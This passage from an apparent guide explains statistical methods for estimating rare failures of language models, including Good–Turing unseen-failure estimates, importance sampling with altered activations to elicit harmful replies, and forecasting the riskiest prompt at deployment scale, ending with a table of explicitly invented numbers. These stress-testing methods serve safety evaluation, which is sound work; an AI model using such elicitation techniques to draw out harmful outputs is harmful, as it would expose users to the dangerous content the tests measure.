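Suppose a developer finds 200 of the successor's failures in a random sample and sorts them by cause. If 12 causes appear only once, about 6% of the successor's failures probably have causes that aren't in the sample. If the successor fails 1% of the time, failures with these unseen causes would make up about 60 in every 100,000 replies.

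Böhme (2018) applied this idea to software testing in *STADS*. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, but can estimate fairly well how many from the number of species caught only once or twice. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each program behavior, such as the path the input takes through the code, as a species. If the testing tool can recognize a security flaw but hasn't found any, the first one it finds would be a new species. The chance that the next input reveals a flaw is therefore at most the chance that it reveals any new species.

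Böhme checked the estimators on six programs, using 8.2 months of testing in total by the fuzzer AFL. The estimators had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as testing continued. This was encouraging because they assume random sampling, while AFL chooses new inputs based on what earlier ones revealed.

The estimate applies only to the search that produced the sample. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a similar or less efficient fuzzer, finds a flaw that the tester missed. Likewise, a Good–Turing estimate from user complaints predicts how likely the next complaint is to be of a new kind, but it doesn't cover failures that users don't notice.

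The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the failures. If the developer counts every wrong drug dose as a separate cause, the estimate will be much higher than if it groups them as one.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops an estimator designed to have less bias than Good–Turing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends estimation beyond the situations a test set misses completely to include those it covers too few times for reliable results.

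### Estimating rare failures from small tests

A model may pass a test case hundreds of times and still fail it occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

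Sampling 10,000 answers per prompt is slow, so Angell's team used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change:

estimated risk = average of (chance of the reply under the real model ÷ chance under the altered model), counting harmless replies as zero

Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the real model is a thousandth as likely to write each one. The estimated rate for the real model is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. The weighted sample's condition applies here too, so the altered model must have some chance of producing every reply that the real one could.

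The method requires access to the model's weights, and it estimates the risk for one prompt at a time. Small differences in wording can change that risk enormously. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated risk was about 1 in 8 million for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for a reworded version. A developer that tests a fix only on the exact wording of a saved failure may therefore miss a high risk on other wordings.

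*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the variation between prompts. It estimates each prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behavior and uses the ten highest estimates to forecast the highest chance any prompt will have in a much larger deployment. In the paper's model, the negative logarithm of that highest chance shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

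Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a risk of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has a risk of 0.1%. The negative natural logarithms of these risks are 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast is about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risk across 90,000, and report that 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts this accurate can help developers decide whether a risk needs more work, but they are too imprecise to show that a successor is, for example, 30% safer than its predecessor. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. A failure-mined set breaks that assumption because the developer chose its prompts for the bad results they produced.

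Developers can study rare behavior without access to a model's internals, but relating the result to real use is harder. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make models write extremely long replies. Their method starts with random artificial prompts, keeps those with the longest replies, searches for similar prompts and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top 10%, the final group represents 0.1% of the original distribution. The method can produce an estimate with as few as 200 evaluations, but Eshra and colleagues caution that this does not estimate prevalence in deployment, because real users don't write prompts this way.

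### A specimen results table

The table below shows how a developer could report a fix rate with the information needed to interpret it. The numbers are all invented and continue the example of 100,000 replies, but the developer now tests fewer old failures and more old passes. P is the predecessor, S is the successor, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Selection rule | 100,000 replies drawn at random from two weeks of P's deployment; 400 of the 1,000 failures and 4,000 of the 99,000 passes drawn at random for testing |
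| Weights | 2.5 for each old failure, 24.75 for each old pass |
| Use in training | None of these cases; their causes held out too |
| Fix rate (F) | 320 of 400, or 80% (76–84%) |
| Same-model fix rate | 160 of 400, or 40% (35–45%) |
| New-failure rate (R) | 20 of 4,000, or 0.50% (0.31–0.77%) |
| New-failure rate when P runs again | 16 of 4,000, or 0.40% (0.23–0.65%) |
| Estimated prevalence, P | 1,000 per 100,000 replies (940–1,060) |
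| Estimated prevalence, S | 695 per 100,000 replies (500–970) |

S passes 80% of P's old failures. After correction for the same-model fix rate, S has removed 67% of the repeatable failures. But its estimated failure rate on conversations like P's is only 30% lower than P's, because S also fails some cases that P passed. The improvement is probably real, since the upper limit for R is below the break-even rate of 0.81%, but the improvement could be small.

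A developer that has only user-reported failures can fill in the two fix rates and describe how it found the cases. It should leave the new-failure and prevalence rows blank, because it can't calculate those values from the reported failures alone.
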